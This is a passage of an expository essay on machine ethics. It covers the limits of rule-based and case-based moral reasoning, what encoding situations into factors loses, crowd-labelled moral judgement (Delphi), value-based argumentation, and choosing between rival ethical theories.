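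The refutation won't make machines reason any faster, either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

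Rule-following machines also face computational limits. Checking whether a formula is valid in a possible-worlds logic is often PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Bringsjord and colleagues based their hospital robots on a family of logics, and Stenseke reports that for a fragment of that family, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it could be true. Computers can always handle one defeasible deontic logic quickly, but it has only simple propositions, their negations, and operators for obligation and permission, so a rule about every patient in a hospital has to list them one by one.

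Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is fair if such machines must always find the best action. But the conclusion matters less than it seems to, because people don't always find the best action either, and the results describe the worst case. Theorem provers handled the hospital example and Gewirth's argument in seconds.

Accepting an approximate answer brings back the need to specify a standard in advance. If the best plan has a value of 100 and a fast method finds one with a value of 50, somebody must already have decided whether 50 is good enough. Simple rules like "don't lie" avoid the search for a plan, but they need exceptions.

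### Do cases avoid the problem?

A case-based program doesn't need a definition of harm or a complete list of exceptions. McLaren designed SIROCCO to rely on past applications of engineering principles because he doubted that anyone could define the principles themselves. Courts can also distinguish a precedent when an unexpected consideration comes up, so nobody has to foresee it. Checking a decision against precedents takes little computation.

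But someone still has to decide which factors a new case has, and the factors are general terms like "vehicle". Suppose the restaurant that sued a rival over a sauce had kept its recipe in a folder marked "confidential" that all forty employees could open, instead of locking it away. If that counts as taking security measures ($p_1$), the situation is $\{p_1,d_1\}$, and under the reason model Mason's case forces a decision for the restaurant. If it doesn't, the situation is just $\{d_1\}$, and Mason's case doesn't help the restaurant. The whole dispute depends on whether a label on a folder is a security measure, which the formal model can't determine.

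A court could settle the point and leave a precedent about labelled folders, but the next case might involve a password that everyone in the kitchen knows. Cases let people postpone these decisions until they can see the facts, which is an advantage over rules written in advance, but somebody still has to make the decisions. Someone also has to add an unforeseen consideration to the program's vocabulary before the program can use it to distinguish cases. CATO, for example, can't take account of a fact for which it has no factor.

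### Can a language model do the encoding?

In 2026 the obvious solution is to have a language model read the situation and supply the factors or propositions, and for world knowledge this is a strong one. A current model can work out that driving into a tower of cans will knock it over, and a programmer doesn't have to specify that cake is better than death. Much of what Briggs expected only in the far future is now ordinary. But neither a model nor a person can tell from the operator's word alone whether the absent owner gave the tower away.

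In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 of CATO's legal factors in the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) of three small open models. Language models wrote and labelled thousands of short passages about business disputes, such as one about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. People checked 220 of the passages and agreed with the labels on 217. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a passage expressed it.

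The classifiers were almost perfect on passages they hadn't seen, scoring between 0.998 and 1 for every factor in every model. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, with no language model, did nearly as well, so the wording of the passages evidently made the factors easy to identify. The experiment therefore shows that the models contain information about the factors, but not that they recognise a factor when the wording is unfamiliar. It also didn't test real judgments, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts.

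Zhang and Ashley also broke the activations into separate features and looked for the best single one for each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was best for two factors that CATO keeps apart: that a product *could be* reverse-engineered and that the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it. They could still identify actual reverse engineering almost perfectly from the full activations, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model confuses the two factors. But it suggests testing any model that encodes cases by changing the legally important fact while leaving the wording nearly the same. Zhang and Ashley propose, for example, passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

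A language model helps least with open texture. It can give an answer about the labelled folder, but that answer is only one defensible reading, and another model may give a different one, as happened with Vernie and Grabmair's models on the AI Act. Better models would make fewer translation mistakes, but they wouldn't settle which reading is right. Disagreement between models can still be useful. If several models encode Victor's case and differ only on whether his client's decision was informed, a program could withhold its verdict and refer that point to a person.

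## What is lost when a situation is turned into factors or propositions?

Even if that person settles whether the client's decision was informed, and every other term in Victor's case is clear, the encoded record can leave out something important. In one version of the case, a mistake by Victor would cost his client a $200 filing fee, and in another she would lose the home she has pledged as security. The earlier proof used only two facts, that Victor is her lawyer and that she reasonably needs to know about his inexperience. Both facts hold in both versions, so the program gives the same verdict, that Victor must tell her.

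That seems right in both versions, but suppose the papers are due this afternoon, the client is at her father's funeral, and Victor can only tell her by phoning her there. He should phone if her home is at risk, but not if only $200 is. A programmer could add the proposition "telling her now would intrude on her grief" and a rule about when an intrusion excuses silence. The program still couldn't give both answers, because the new proposition is also true in both versions.

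The argument is general. Let $e(x)$ be the encoding of situation $x$, and let $v$ be the procedure that turns an encoding into a verdict. Then

$$e(x)=e(y)\;\Rightarrow\;v(e(x))=v(e(y)).$$

Improving $v$ doesn't help, whether it is a theorem prover or a search through precedents. The programmer has to change $e$, for example by adding the proposition "the client's home is at risk", and would then need another for a client who could lose her pension. Lawyers also leave things out when they describe a case to a judge, but a judge who suspects that something is missing can ask about it. A program like the one for the Nationality Act can prompt its user only about conditions in its rules.

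### How much is at stake?

CATO's factors leave out amounts, although amounts matter in the law behind them. Bench-Capon points out that under the *Restatement of Torts*, courts should consider how widely known the information is among outsiders, how much effort or money the plaintiff spent on it, and how easily others could duplicate it.

To turn an amount into a factor, someone has to choose a threshold. Differences between amounts on the same side of the threshold are then lost. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) treats disclosures to outsiders this way. Suppose the threshold is ten outsiders. A plaintiff who told nine people then has the same encoding as one who told nobody, but a different encoding from one who told ten.

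HYPO's dimensions kept some of these amounts. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, work with a version of Horty's result model that uses dimensions throughout. A precedent with facts $G$ that side $s$ won forces a new situation $F$ to go to $s$ if

$$G(d)\preceq_s F(d)\quad\text{for every dimension }d,$$

which means that the new case is at least as good for $s$ as the precedent on each dimension. Victor's case could have two dimensions, the money at stake and the number of similar transactions he has handled. Suppose a lawyer who had handled two such transactions had to disclose this to a client with $50,000 at stake. Victor has handled none, so he must tell a client who could lose a $300,000 home. The precedent doesn't bind him if only $200 is at stake.

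Keeping differences of degree can mean that no finite set of precedents decides every case. Van Woerkom and colleagues show this with a person's age and number of previous offences as the dimensions for judging the risk of reoffending. Greater age suggests a low risk, more offences suggest a high one, and neither dimension has an upper limit. The same proof works for Victor's case, because more experience favours silence and more money at stake favours telling. A lawyer might have handled one more transaction than any lawyer who had to tell, and have a client with a dollar more at stake than any client whose lawyer could keep quiet. The precedents for telling wouldn't bind this lawyer, who has more experience than all the lawyers in them, and the precedents for silence wouldn't either, because more money is at stake. Capping a dimension can solve the problem, but it discards differences of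 degree above the cap. In one of Van Woerkom and colleagues' data sets, it was enough to treat all ages from 100 upwards as a single value and add one case.

Some facts can't be ranked, such as a client's line of business. Van Woerkom and colleagues write that if nobody can rank the values of a dimension, no case can force the outcome of another. By their own definition, this is slightly too strong, since a precedent about a baker could still bind a case about another baker, though not one about a florist.

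### Facts that affect each other

The result model compares cases one dimension at a time, so it assumes that no fact changes the significance of another. Van Woerkom and colleagues give a counterexample from earlier work by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. If someone once stayed in because of rain alone, the model requires them to stay in when it is both raining and hot, because the new case has an extra reason to stay in. The model then forces a wrong answer, which is worse than having no precedent.

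A programmer can add a separate factor for rain and heat together. But 26 factors form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three, and someone would have to work out which of these combinations have unexpected effects.

Other facts trade off against each other. In an example that Bench-Capon discusses, the question is whether people who moved abroad have changed their fiscal domicile, roughly the country where they owe tax. Someone who was away for 36 months and earned 60% of their income abroad has changed it, and so has someone with 60 months and 20%. Someone with 48 months and 20% has not. Bench-Capon suggests a single factor for whether the income is sufficient given the absence, with a line fitted to the precedents. For $m$ months and $p$ percent, his line amounts to

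$$p\ge 120-\tfrac{5}{3}m.$$

After 48 months, this line requires 40% of income to come from abroad, although no court has decided that. A court could accept 30% without contradicting any of the three precedents, and Bench-Capon acknowledges that other lines and curves are possible.

The line also sets a trade-off between time and income, so that three more months abroad make up for five percentage points of income. Trade-secret law needs a similar trade-off, because a stolen secret can save a defendant time, money or both. Numerical weights keep the amounts and let one fact compensate for another, but no fixed weights could reproduce the judgements in the four cases used to train MedEthEx.

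### Order and history

A set of propositions has no order. Suppose a program records that Victor told his client about his inexperience and that she signed the papers. The record is the same whether he told her before she signed, when she could still go to another lawyer, or afterwards, when it was too late. The event calculus described earlier avoids this by recording when things happen. The programmer then has to decide which differences in timing matter, since even five events can happen in 120 different orders.

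A list of factors about a dispute, however long, also leaves out which court decided the case and whether the decision was later overruled. In an example by Di Florio and colleagues, six precedents are relevant to a new case, and the plaintiff won four of them. Two of the six come from county courts, whose decisions bind nobody, and the Supreme Court later overruled another.

Dates can also be too precise. Di Florio and colleagues allow a program to treat decisions from the same week as simultaneous, because the judges in one case might not have been able to read the decision in the other.

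### Why did the earlier case come out that way?

A record of facts and outcome omits the court's reasons, though the reason model restores some of them. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the reasons matter. Halsbury is associated with the view that a precedent influences later cases mainly through its arguments, while Goodhart thought the facts mattered most. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) compared these views using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It measured how much information a precedent's text shares with the outcome of a later case that cites it. The arguments shared 0.38 nats and the facts 0.18 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

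This suggests that a program that stores only facts and outcomes loses information useful for prediction, at least in this court. The result doesn't establish how the judges reasoned. Judges also restate important facts in their arguments, so the two measurements may overlap.

Even if a program stores the reason, someone has to choose how abstractly to describe it. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, discuss a family in which the parents want to be consistent about ice cream:

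| Child | At home | At school | Ice cream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Folded his clothes | Was inattentive | Yes |
| Emma | Made her bed | Interrupted the teacher | Undecided |

If Max got ice cream because good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Emma should get it too. But if the reason was that folding clothes outweighs inattention, his case doesn't decide hers. Bench-Capon objected to the more abstract reason because interrupting a teacher may be worse than not listening, and "bad behaviour at school" hides that difference.

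Prakken and van Woerkom reply that the abstract factors can have magnitudes as well. In their encoding, making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does, and interrupting is worse than inattention. Emma therefore behaved better than Max at home but worse at school, so her parents may refuse her ice cream. If she had only been inattentive, they would have to give it to her. Comparing only the basic facts would not establish this obligation, because Emma didn't fold her clothes. The reply works, but it requires somebody to rank bed-making above clothes-folding before the parents have compared them.

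Outcomes can also depend on facts that nobody recorded. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the result model to 5,873 records of people arrested in the United States. Each record listed six facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the rest. One 23-year-old man with eleven previous offences didn't reoffend, which by *a fortiori* reasoning contradicts 1,765 records of people who did. These outcomes are behaviour rather than judges' decisions, and one person's behaviour sets no precedent for another's. When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and previous offences and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule, the records became fully consistent. So if a collection of real judgements were this inconsistent, one possible explanation would be that the judges had relied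 on something the encoding left out.

### How strong is the verdict?

A theorem prover either finds a proof that Victor must tell his client or it doesn't. The proof doesn't show how strong the duty is, which Victor needs to know to decide whether to phone the funeral. Precedents in Horty's models have the same limitation, since they either force an outcome or leave the court free to decide.

The verdict also omits how much people disagreed about it. The ethicists who tested GenEth were unanimous on some questions and divided on others, but its rule picks an action the same way for both. A doctor who knew the ethicists were divided might ask a colleague before following the verdict.

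Numerical penalties like those in the Pac-Man experiment restore some of this information. If the best option has a penalty of 3 and the next best a penalty of 4, the choice was close. But that gap depends on numbers a programmer chose, and doubling one of them could reverse the result.

### What does finer detail cost?

Most of these remedies make the encoding finer, so fewer precedents match a new case exactly. Suppose there are 150 precedents on an issue that depends on five points, the most that any issue has in Bench-Capon's arrangement of trade-secret law:

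| Possible values for each point | Combinations of five points | Share that 150 precedents could match exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | All |
| 4 | 1,024 | 15% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.15% |

*A fortiori* reasoning lets a precedent govern cases that don't match it exactly, but it too covers fewer cases as dimensions are added. Suppose a new case has an independent, even chance on each dimension of being at least as favorable to the earlier winner as the precedent was. With five dimensions, the precedent binds one new case in 32, and with ten, one in 1,024. A record with every detail of Victor's situation would avoid the same-encoding problem, but it would match only his situation.

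One way around this is to store cases as ordinary text and judge their relevance later. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this on decisions about whether to remove Reddit comments and how toxic to rate social media posts. Their method finds past cases with similar text. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or inapplicable, and the precedents determine the decision. In four of the five groups, this matched the group's reference decisions significantly more often than applying written guidelines did. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models.

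With this method, the client's home stays in the record even if nobody thought to make it a factor. But to save work, Chen and Zhang record only whether a precedent applies, not why. If Victor objected to a precedent, he could see that someone had thought it applied but not which similarity they had relied on. The search can also miss important differences, because a story about a $200 fee and one about a home may be worded almost identically.

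### Why leave anything out?

Some abstraction is necessary, because treating like cases alike requires ignoring some of their differences. Knowing the weather on the day of each theft, for example, would not make a court fairer. The factors that Zhang and Ashley looked for in language models are useful because many different stories share them.

Ignoring details can also prevent bias. If two of Victor's clients differ only in their accents, and the encoding has no place for accents, they must receive the same verdict by the same-encoding argument. But the person doing the encoding may hear the accent and judge one client less able to understand the risks. A recorded fact, such as an address, can also act as a proxy for an omitted one.

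In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how extra detail affects the moral judgements of 22 language models. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule. For example, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They changed the descriptions while trying to keep the available actions and main outcomes fixed. One kind of change spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another added vivid suffering such as terrified screams, and a third replaced strangers with family.

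Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A yes-or-no record would not show many of these shifts, since a model that moves from 20% to 30% still usually follows the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted, by 12 points for relationships, 11 for emotion and 8 for consequences. On average, the models responded most to consequences. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study shifted less than the older ones.

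The experiment doesn't show that all these shifts were mistakes. If the hostages suffer equally in both versions, a description of their screams adds no reason to kill, and leaving it out of the encoding helps the decision-maker. A phrase that spells out the benefits, such as "to prevent greater loss of life", is less clearly irrelevant because it may tell the reader something new about the stakes. Family ties are an even harder case, because whether the encoding should include them depends partly on who has to make the decision. Many people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, but a judge is supposed to ignore such ties.

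## Whose judgements do the cases and rules record?

A parent and a judge can rightly weigh the same facts differently. A stored case or rule usually records only one point of view, and it is often not the view of the people the decision affects.

### Sixty to forty

Suppose a care home wants to put microphones in its residents' bedrooms so that staff can hear if someone falls. A researcher building a case base asks the 40 residents, along with 60 relatives and staff members, whether they approve. All the residents object, and everyone else approves. The researcher goes with the majority and stores the case as "approved".

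A program that uses this record can't distinguish this case, where all 40 residents object and the 60 other people approve, from one where the 40 objectors are spread among residents, relatives and staff. Storing "60% approve" wouldn't help, because the percentage is the same in both cases. The record would have to break the votes down by group.

The label can also decide cases where the vote would have gone the other way. In a second care home with the same recorded factors, 80 of the 100 people might be residents. If the residents there also opposed the microphones and everyone else supported them, the vote would be 80 to 20 against. But under the result model, the first case forces the program to approve them.

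If the residents are outvoted 60 to 40 on each of 1,000 questions, none of the labels reflect their views, even though they hold 40% of the opinions. A program that learned the labels perfectly would be 100% accurate, and its score would not show that it disagreed with the residents on every question.

Small panels add an element of chance. If the researcher asks only three of the 100 people, chosen at random, the probability that most of them approve is

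$$\frac{\binom{60}{3}+\binom{60}{2}\cdot 40}{\binom{100}{3}}\approx 0.65.$$

The same population would produce the opposite label about one time in three, and the panel would include no residents about one time in five.

Breaking the votes down doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail. Drivers may all object to a speed camera outside a school, and the camera certainly affects them, but it also affects the children who cross the road. Someone has to decide whose view counts for more, and a label alone doesn't show that this decision was made.

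Asking experts can leave out the people affected. MedEthEx learned from bioethicists' answers about refusals of treatment, and no patient scored how bad it is to have a doctor try again to change your mind. The experts' answers are still useful, since they may have seen many such patients and know more about the consequences. The court in Johnson's case took a middle course by considering what a reasonable patient would want to know. This standard takes the patient's point of view instead of the surgeon's, though real patients may want to know more or less.

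Rules can also erase individual perspectives. The Missouri rule in Victor's case starts with "for all $x$, $y$ and $p$", so it covers every lawyer, client and fact. It can still reflect each client's perspective, because $N(y,p)$ depends on what the particular client $y$ reasonably needs to know. But the differences between clients are lost if a programmer fills in $N$ from a standard checklist, which is the easiest way to do it.

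### Delphi and the average judgement

Delphi is a language model that predicts moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated, white crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) in the United States. Delphi generalises from these examples rather than looking up precedents or applying written principles. Its generalisations are often sensible. For example, it classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

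Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time on situations it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which is now an old model. Like the perfect score in the care-home example, these figures measure agreement with the labels and don't show whether the labels are right. Jiang and colleagues also collected five answers to each question in a separate, difficult set, and counted the majority's answer as correct even when the five people disagreed.

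Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticise the first paper on Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They recall a contest where people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the true weight. They consider it a category error to average moral judgements in the same way, because moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check.

Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers can still accept most of this objection. Averaging people's judgements removes their errors only when those errors cancel out, so it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share. Talat and colleagues mention discrimination against Roma people, which the majority supports in some parts of Europe. Adding more crowd workers from those places would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

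Their second criticism is that Delphi's predictions become prescriptions. Its builders describe it as a model of what people think, but "it's wrong" is a verdict on what someone should do. Conflicting judgements are useful for describing people's views, but a program that must give one verdict has to remove the conflict. Talat and colleagues add that people form their ethics partly through debate, and nobody can debate an average of many people's answers. The crowd workers don't know what new verdicts Delphi derives from their answers, and no individual has to defend those verdicts.

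Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi represents a limited part of the population and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They published the judgements without endorsing them all. To defend the method, they cite Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. His later method of reflective equilibrium also lets principles correct the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding such corrections.

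Jiang and colleagues first tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and about 6% of those about rich, poor and other socioeconomic groups. When "have" was changed to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so the rejections may partly have reflected the world as it is. Jiang and colleagues then had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from its public website, many of them about race and gender. Training Delphi on the corrected answers as well reduced the overall rejection rate for the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

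The other correction combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including those against killing and causing pain. A solver looked for the largest consistent set of judgements from both sources. This improved accuracy on difficult questions by 3.7% and reduced it on ordinary ones by 2.0%.

These repairs reduce some errors, but adopting them means accepting the critics' main point. The list of human rights is a standard that didn't come from the crowd, and it is needed only because the crowd can be wrong. It also catches only mistakes that conflict with a listed right. For example, Delphi classifies eating with your left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean, and that error doesn't conflict with any human right.

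Jiang and colleagues also argue that moral systems around the world have a lot in common, which gives machines something to learn. That is probably true, but majority labels are most harmful on questions where people disagree.

### Letting the public judge the cases

In *Case Repositories*, experts and the public do different jobs. The process aims to collect cases that show how an AI system should respond to difficult requests, and the example is legal advice:

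1. Researchers collect seed cases. They found 33, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users sells their data and wants to know what legal strategy to adopt.
2. Experts name the facts that would change their view of a suitable answer. Twenty legal experts did this in six workshops. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether children play, what data it collects, whether its advertisers collect data too, and how its terms of service are worded.
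3. A language model varies one of these facts at a time. GPT-4 wrote three versions of the game case in which the advertisers collect nothing, collect data separately, or collect it and share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate five kinds of response, which range from a refusal to specific legal advice. They can also edit the variants.

This is better than letting the same experts choose both the relevant facts and the right answers. The variants can also show which fact changed people's judgements. If the ratings drop only when children play the game, the program learns more than it could from a single verdict.

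But the process still takes little account of the players whose data the company sells. The raters score how appropriate a response is, how likely it is to harm the raters themselves, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Neither harm score covers the players, who haven't asked the question, so a rater who worries about them can only call the response inappropriate, and the record won't include the reason.

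### Communities with their own precedents

Chen and Zhang give each community its own case base to avoid a single public verdict. Their method retrieves up to 15 similar cases, all from the same community, and a person or a language model marks which of them are precedents. The most common outcome among the precedents becomes the decision, and the most similar case breaks ties.

The experiment covered three Reddit forums and two groups of people who rated how toxic posts were. One group had seen toxic posts online but had never been targeted by one, and the other had also been targeted. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with written guidelines.

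| Group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe personal conflicts and others judge who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the moderators tolerate a lot of borderline comments.

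r/AmItheAsshole was also the exception in another test, where people saw the same past cases but could decide however they liked. On that forum they did 20 points better than people with written guidelines, while in the other four groups they did no better. So precedents may need to be binding to be useful in some communities, and may work better as non-binding examples in others.

The results for people come from small samples. Those for r/Coronavirus come from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang had also planned to include raters who had neither seen nor been targeted by toxic posts, but couldn't find any.

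The recorded answers still don't show disagreement within each community. In the forums, the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done, though members may have disagreed with them. In the toxicity groups, it was the average rating, rounded to a whole number. If half the raters give a post 1 (harmless) and the other half give it 5 (extremely toxic), the stored answer is 3, even though no rater chose it.

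### Arguments for different audiences

A separate case base for the care-home residents would record that they object to the microphones, but not that they care more about privacy than about falls. Value-based argumentation represents such differences directly. In this method, which Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, introduced, each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. An argument $a$ defeats an argument $b$ for audience $P$ if

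$$a\text{ attacks }b\quad\text{and not}\quad \mathrm{val}(b)\succ_P \mathrm{val}(a).$$

In other words, an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher.

In Bench-Capon's example, Hal is a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, finds her out, and uses some of hers. There are six arguments about what he may do and what he owes her:

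| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | D, F |
| B | Hal must compensate Carla by replacing the insulin | Property | A, E |
| C | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | B |
| D | Poverty does not excuse theft | Property | C |
| E | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | A |
| F | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | C |

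An audience that ranks life above property reasons as follows:

1. Only B attacks E, and the attack fails because property ranks below life. The audience accepts E.
2. E defeats A, so the audience rejects A.
3. A was the only argument against D and F, so the audience accepts both.
4. F defeats C, so the audience rejects C.
5. C was the only argument against B, so the audience accepts B.

An audience that puts property first accepts B immediately, because C's attack on it fails. B then defeats A and E, so the audience accepts D and F and rejects C. The two audiences disagree about E but both accept B, D and F. Hal must replace the insulin whichever value an audience ranks higher. Bench-Capon calls arguments that survive every ranking objectively acceptable.

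The agreement depends on Carla's being diabetic. If she isn't, argument E no longer applies. The audience that puts life first then accepts A and C, and so concludes that Hal owes her nothing. The audience that puts property first still accepts B, D and F, so the two audiences no longer agree on any of the arguments.

E is also the argument Carla would be most likely to raise. If the people who listed the arguments had forgotten that she needs insulin too, the audience that puts life first would have excused Hal, even with the same values. So the people affected need a chance to add arguments, not just to have their rankings included.

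Sometimes a group needs a shared ranking. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, study how to combine several audiences into one. They assume that everyone already agrees on the list of arguments and on which value each promotes, and they acknowledge that this is restrictive. Even then the result may not make sense. Suppose the people in the care home have these priorities:

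| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Safety | Privacy | Low fees |
| Residents | Privacy | Low fees | Safety |
| Owners | Low fees | Safety | Privacy |

Two of the three groups rank safety above privacy, two rank privacy above low fees, and two rank low fees above safety. No single ranking fits all three majorities. If there is one argument for each value and all three attack each other, majority voting on the attacks leaves every argument defeated by another, so the care home can't accept any of them. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second produces a three-way tie. More generally, Lisowski and colleagues prove that any method of combining people's views about which attacks succeed, if it meets certain natural conditions, will sometimes produce a result that no ranking of values justifies.

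### Separate precedents or common rules?

Letting each group keep its own precedents or ranking preserves disagreement, but some disagreements need settling. The moderators of r/Games and r/Coronavirus can treat the same joke differently without much trouble, because each forum controls only its own pages and users can leave. Hal and Carla, however, need a single answer about what he owes her. Suppose Carla isn't diabetic, and Hal's community puts life first while hers puts property first. He owes her nothing under his community's precedents but must replace her insulin under hers. More cases from either community wouldn't settle the dispute, and choosing whose precedents to use would already decide it.

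One option is to look for a ranking of values that everyone has reason to accept. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, treats rankings of values as subjective but human needs as shared. The fable of the ant and the grasshopper illustrates the idea. A grasshopper that plays all summer may survive if an ant works and shares its food, but if everyone plays, everyone starves. Food is a more basic need than the pleasure of playing, so everyone should work. The same reasoning would rank Hal's life above Carla's property.

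However, this doesn't work well when people risk only their own safety. In the hierarchy of needs that Bench-Capon borrows from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, safety comes well before independence and self-respect. The care home could therefore install the microphones over the residents' objections. A doctor could overrule the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, although the ethicists behind MedEthEx agreed that the doctor should accept his decision.

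A public procedure could also produce common rules. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens help write a constitution for AI. The public would first learn about the subject and contribute ideas, a smaller group would draft the text, and the public would then ratify it. All the most advanced models in a country would have to be trained on the constitution. Anyone who believed an AI system had violated it could complain to an "AI Court", whose published decisions would become precedents for training later models. For example, if the court ruled against a lending system that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, later models could learn from the ruling to avoid the same pattern.

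Abiri presents this as a thought experiment. It would give people the right to contest decisions, which Talat and colleagues found missing in Delphi. The losing side could argue that a precedent doesn't fit their case or was wrong from the start. But the vote on the constitution could split 60 to 40 along the same lines as the care home. A successful complaint might also come too late for the person who made it, because developers can't retrain a model after every ruling.

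The case for common rules is strongest where people share an institution. Two residents with the same needs shouldn't get different treatment because different groups happened to label their cases. But a common rule doesn't have to impose a common answer. The care home could adopt the rule

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Resident}(x)\wedge\neg\text{Consents}(x)\rightarrow\neg\text{Microphone}(x)\big),$$

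which forbids a microphone in the bedroom of any resident who hasn't agreed to one. It applies to everyone alike and lets each resident decide. A resident who is afraid of falling can have a microphone even if the other 39 object.

This works because each bedroom belongs mainly to one person. It doesn't help with the shared lounge, where some residents may want a microphone and others may not. The care home has to choose one answer there. If it records who objected and why, they can reopen the question when circumstances change.

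## How can a machine choose between rival ethical theories?

Suppose the care home asks a program to decide whether to put a microphone in the lounge. A utilitarian program would weigh the falls the microphone might detect against the unease it causes, and might well decide to install it. A program with a rule against recording people who object would decide against it. Both programs could have the same facts, including who objected, and still disagree because they apply different ethical theories. Neither deduction nor comparison with past cases settles which theory to apply.

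A theorem prover can only work from the ethical code it receives, and the formal versions of Kant's ethics assume his test, the categorical imperative, rather than prove it. A prover can show that a theory contradicts itself, but several rival theories are consistent, so it cannot choose between them on that basis.

A case base also has an ethical theory built in, though it is harder to see. MedEthEx scores respect for autonomy as a separate duty. A strict utilitarian would object to this whatever the cases were, because on that view autonomy matters only as far as it makes lives go better. The outcomes also reflect a theory, since ethicists who agreed that a patient may refuse a life-saving antibiotic had already given autonomy more weight than many utilitarians would.

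### Several theories, one dilemma

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a common format for describing a theory to a machine. It records whether consequences decide what is right, who counts morally, and which principles apply. They described four theories this way: utilitarianism, Kantianism, egoism (the right action serves whoever the machine acts for) and a Christian divine command theory based on the Ten Commandments. They then worked through three dilemmas:

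- A train company's control system can divert a runaway train from five people towards one worker.
- Mia, an alcoholic with a caregiver robot, is very drunk and tells it to bring her another drink.
- A smart home detects the family's teenage daughter smoking marijuana where that is illegal. It can tell the police, her parents, only the girl herself, or nobody.

| Theory | Train | Mia | Smart home |
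|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Divert | Refuse | Tell the police |
| Egoism | Divert | Refuse | Tell the parents |
| Kantianism | Don't divert | Bring the drink | Tell the police |
| Divine command | Don't divert | Either | Tell the police |

The format only stores the theories. Rautenbach and Keet supplied the arguments, and some of them are weak. In their egoist argument, Mia's order has no weight because she is 85% drunk, well over the 30% limit in her settings. Their Kantian settings also include a 50% limit, but they disregard it in the Kantian argument and conclude that refusing her would violate her rational autonomy. Another Kantian could reply that an order from someone that drunk is hardly an exercise of reason. So even after someone has chosen a theory, its verdict can depend on who applies it.

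The same approach works with cases. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a robot that helps older adults practise sorting pills and must decide whether to encourage them falsely when they do badly. It has a separate set of cases for each of five ethical theories, based on survey answers from 22 ethics experts, and another for "folk morality", based on answers from 100 members of the public. Someone has to choose in advance which set the robot uses. Each case records only whether the person is doing acceptably and whether they are calm or frustrated. The robot finds the matching case and picks an action at random, with probabilities taken from the survey. If 60% of the answers favoured deception, it would deceive people in that situation about 60% of the time.

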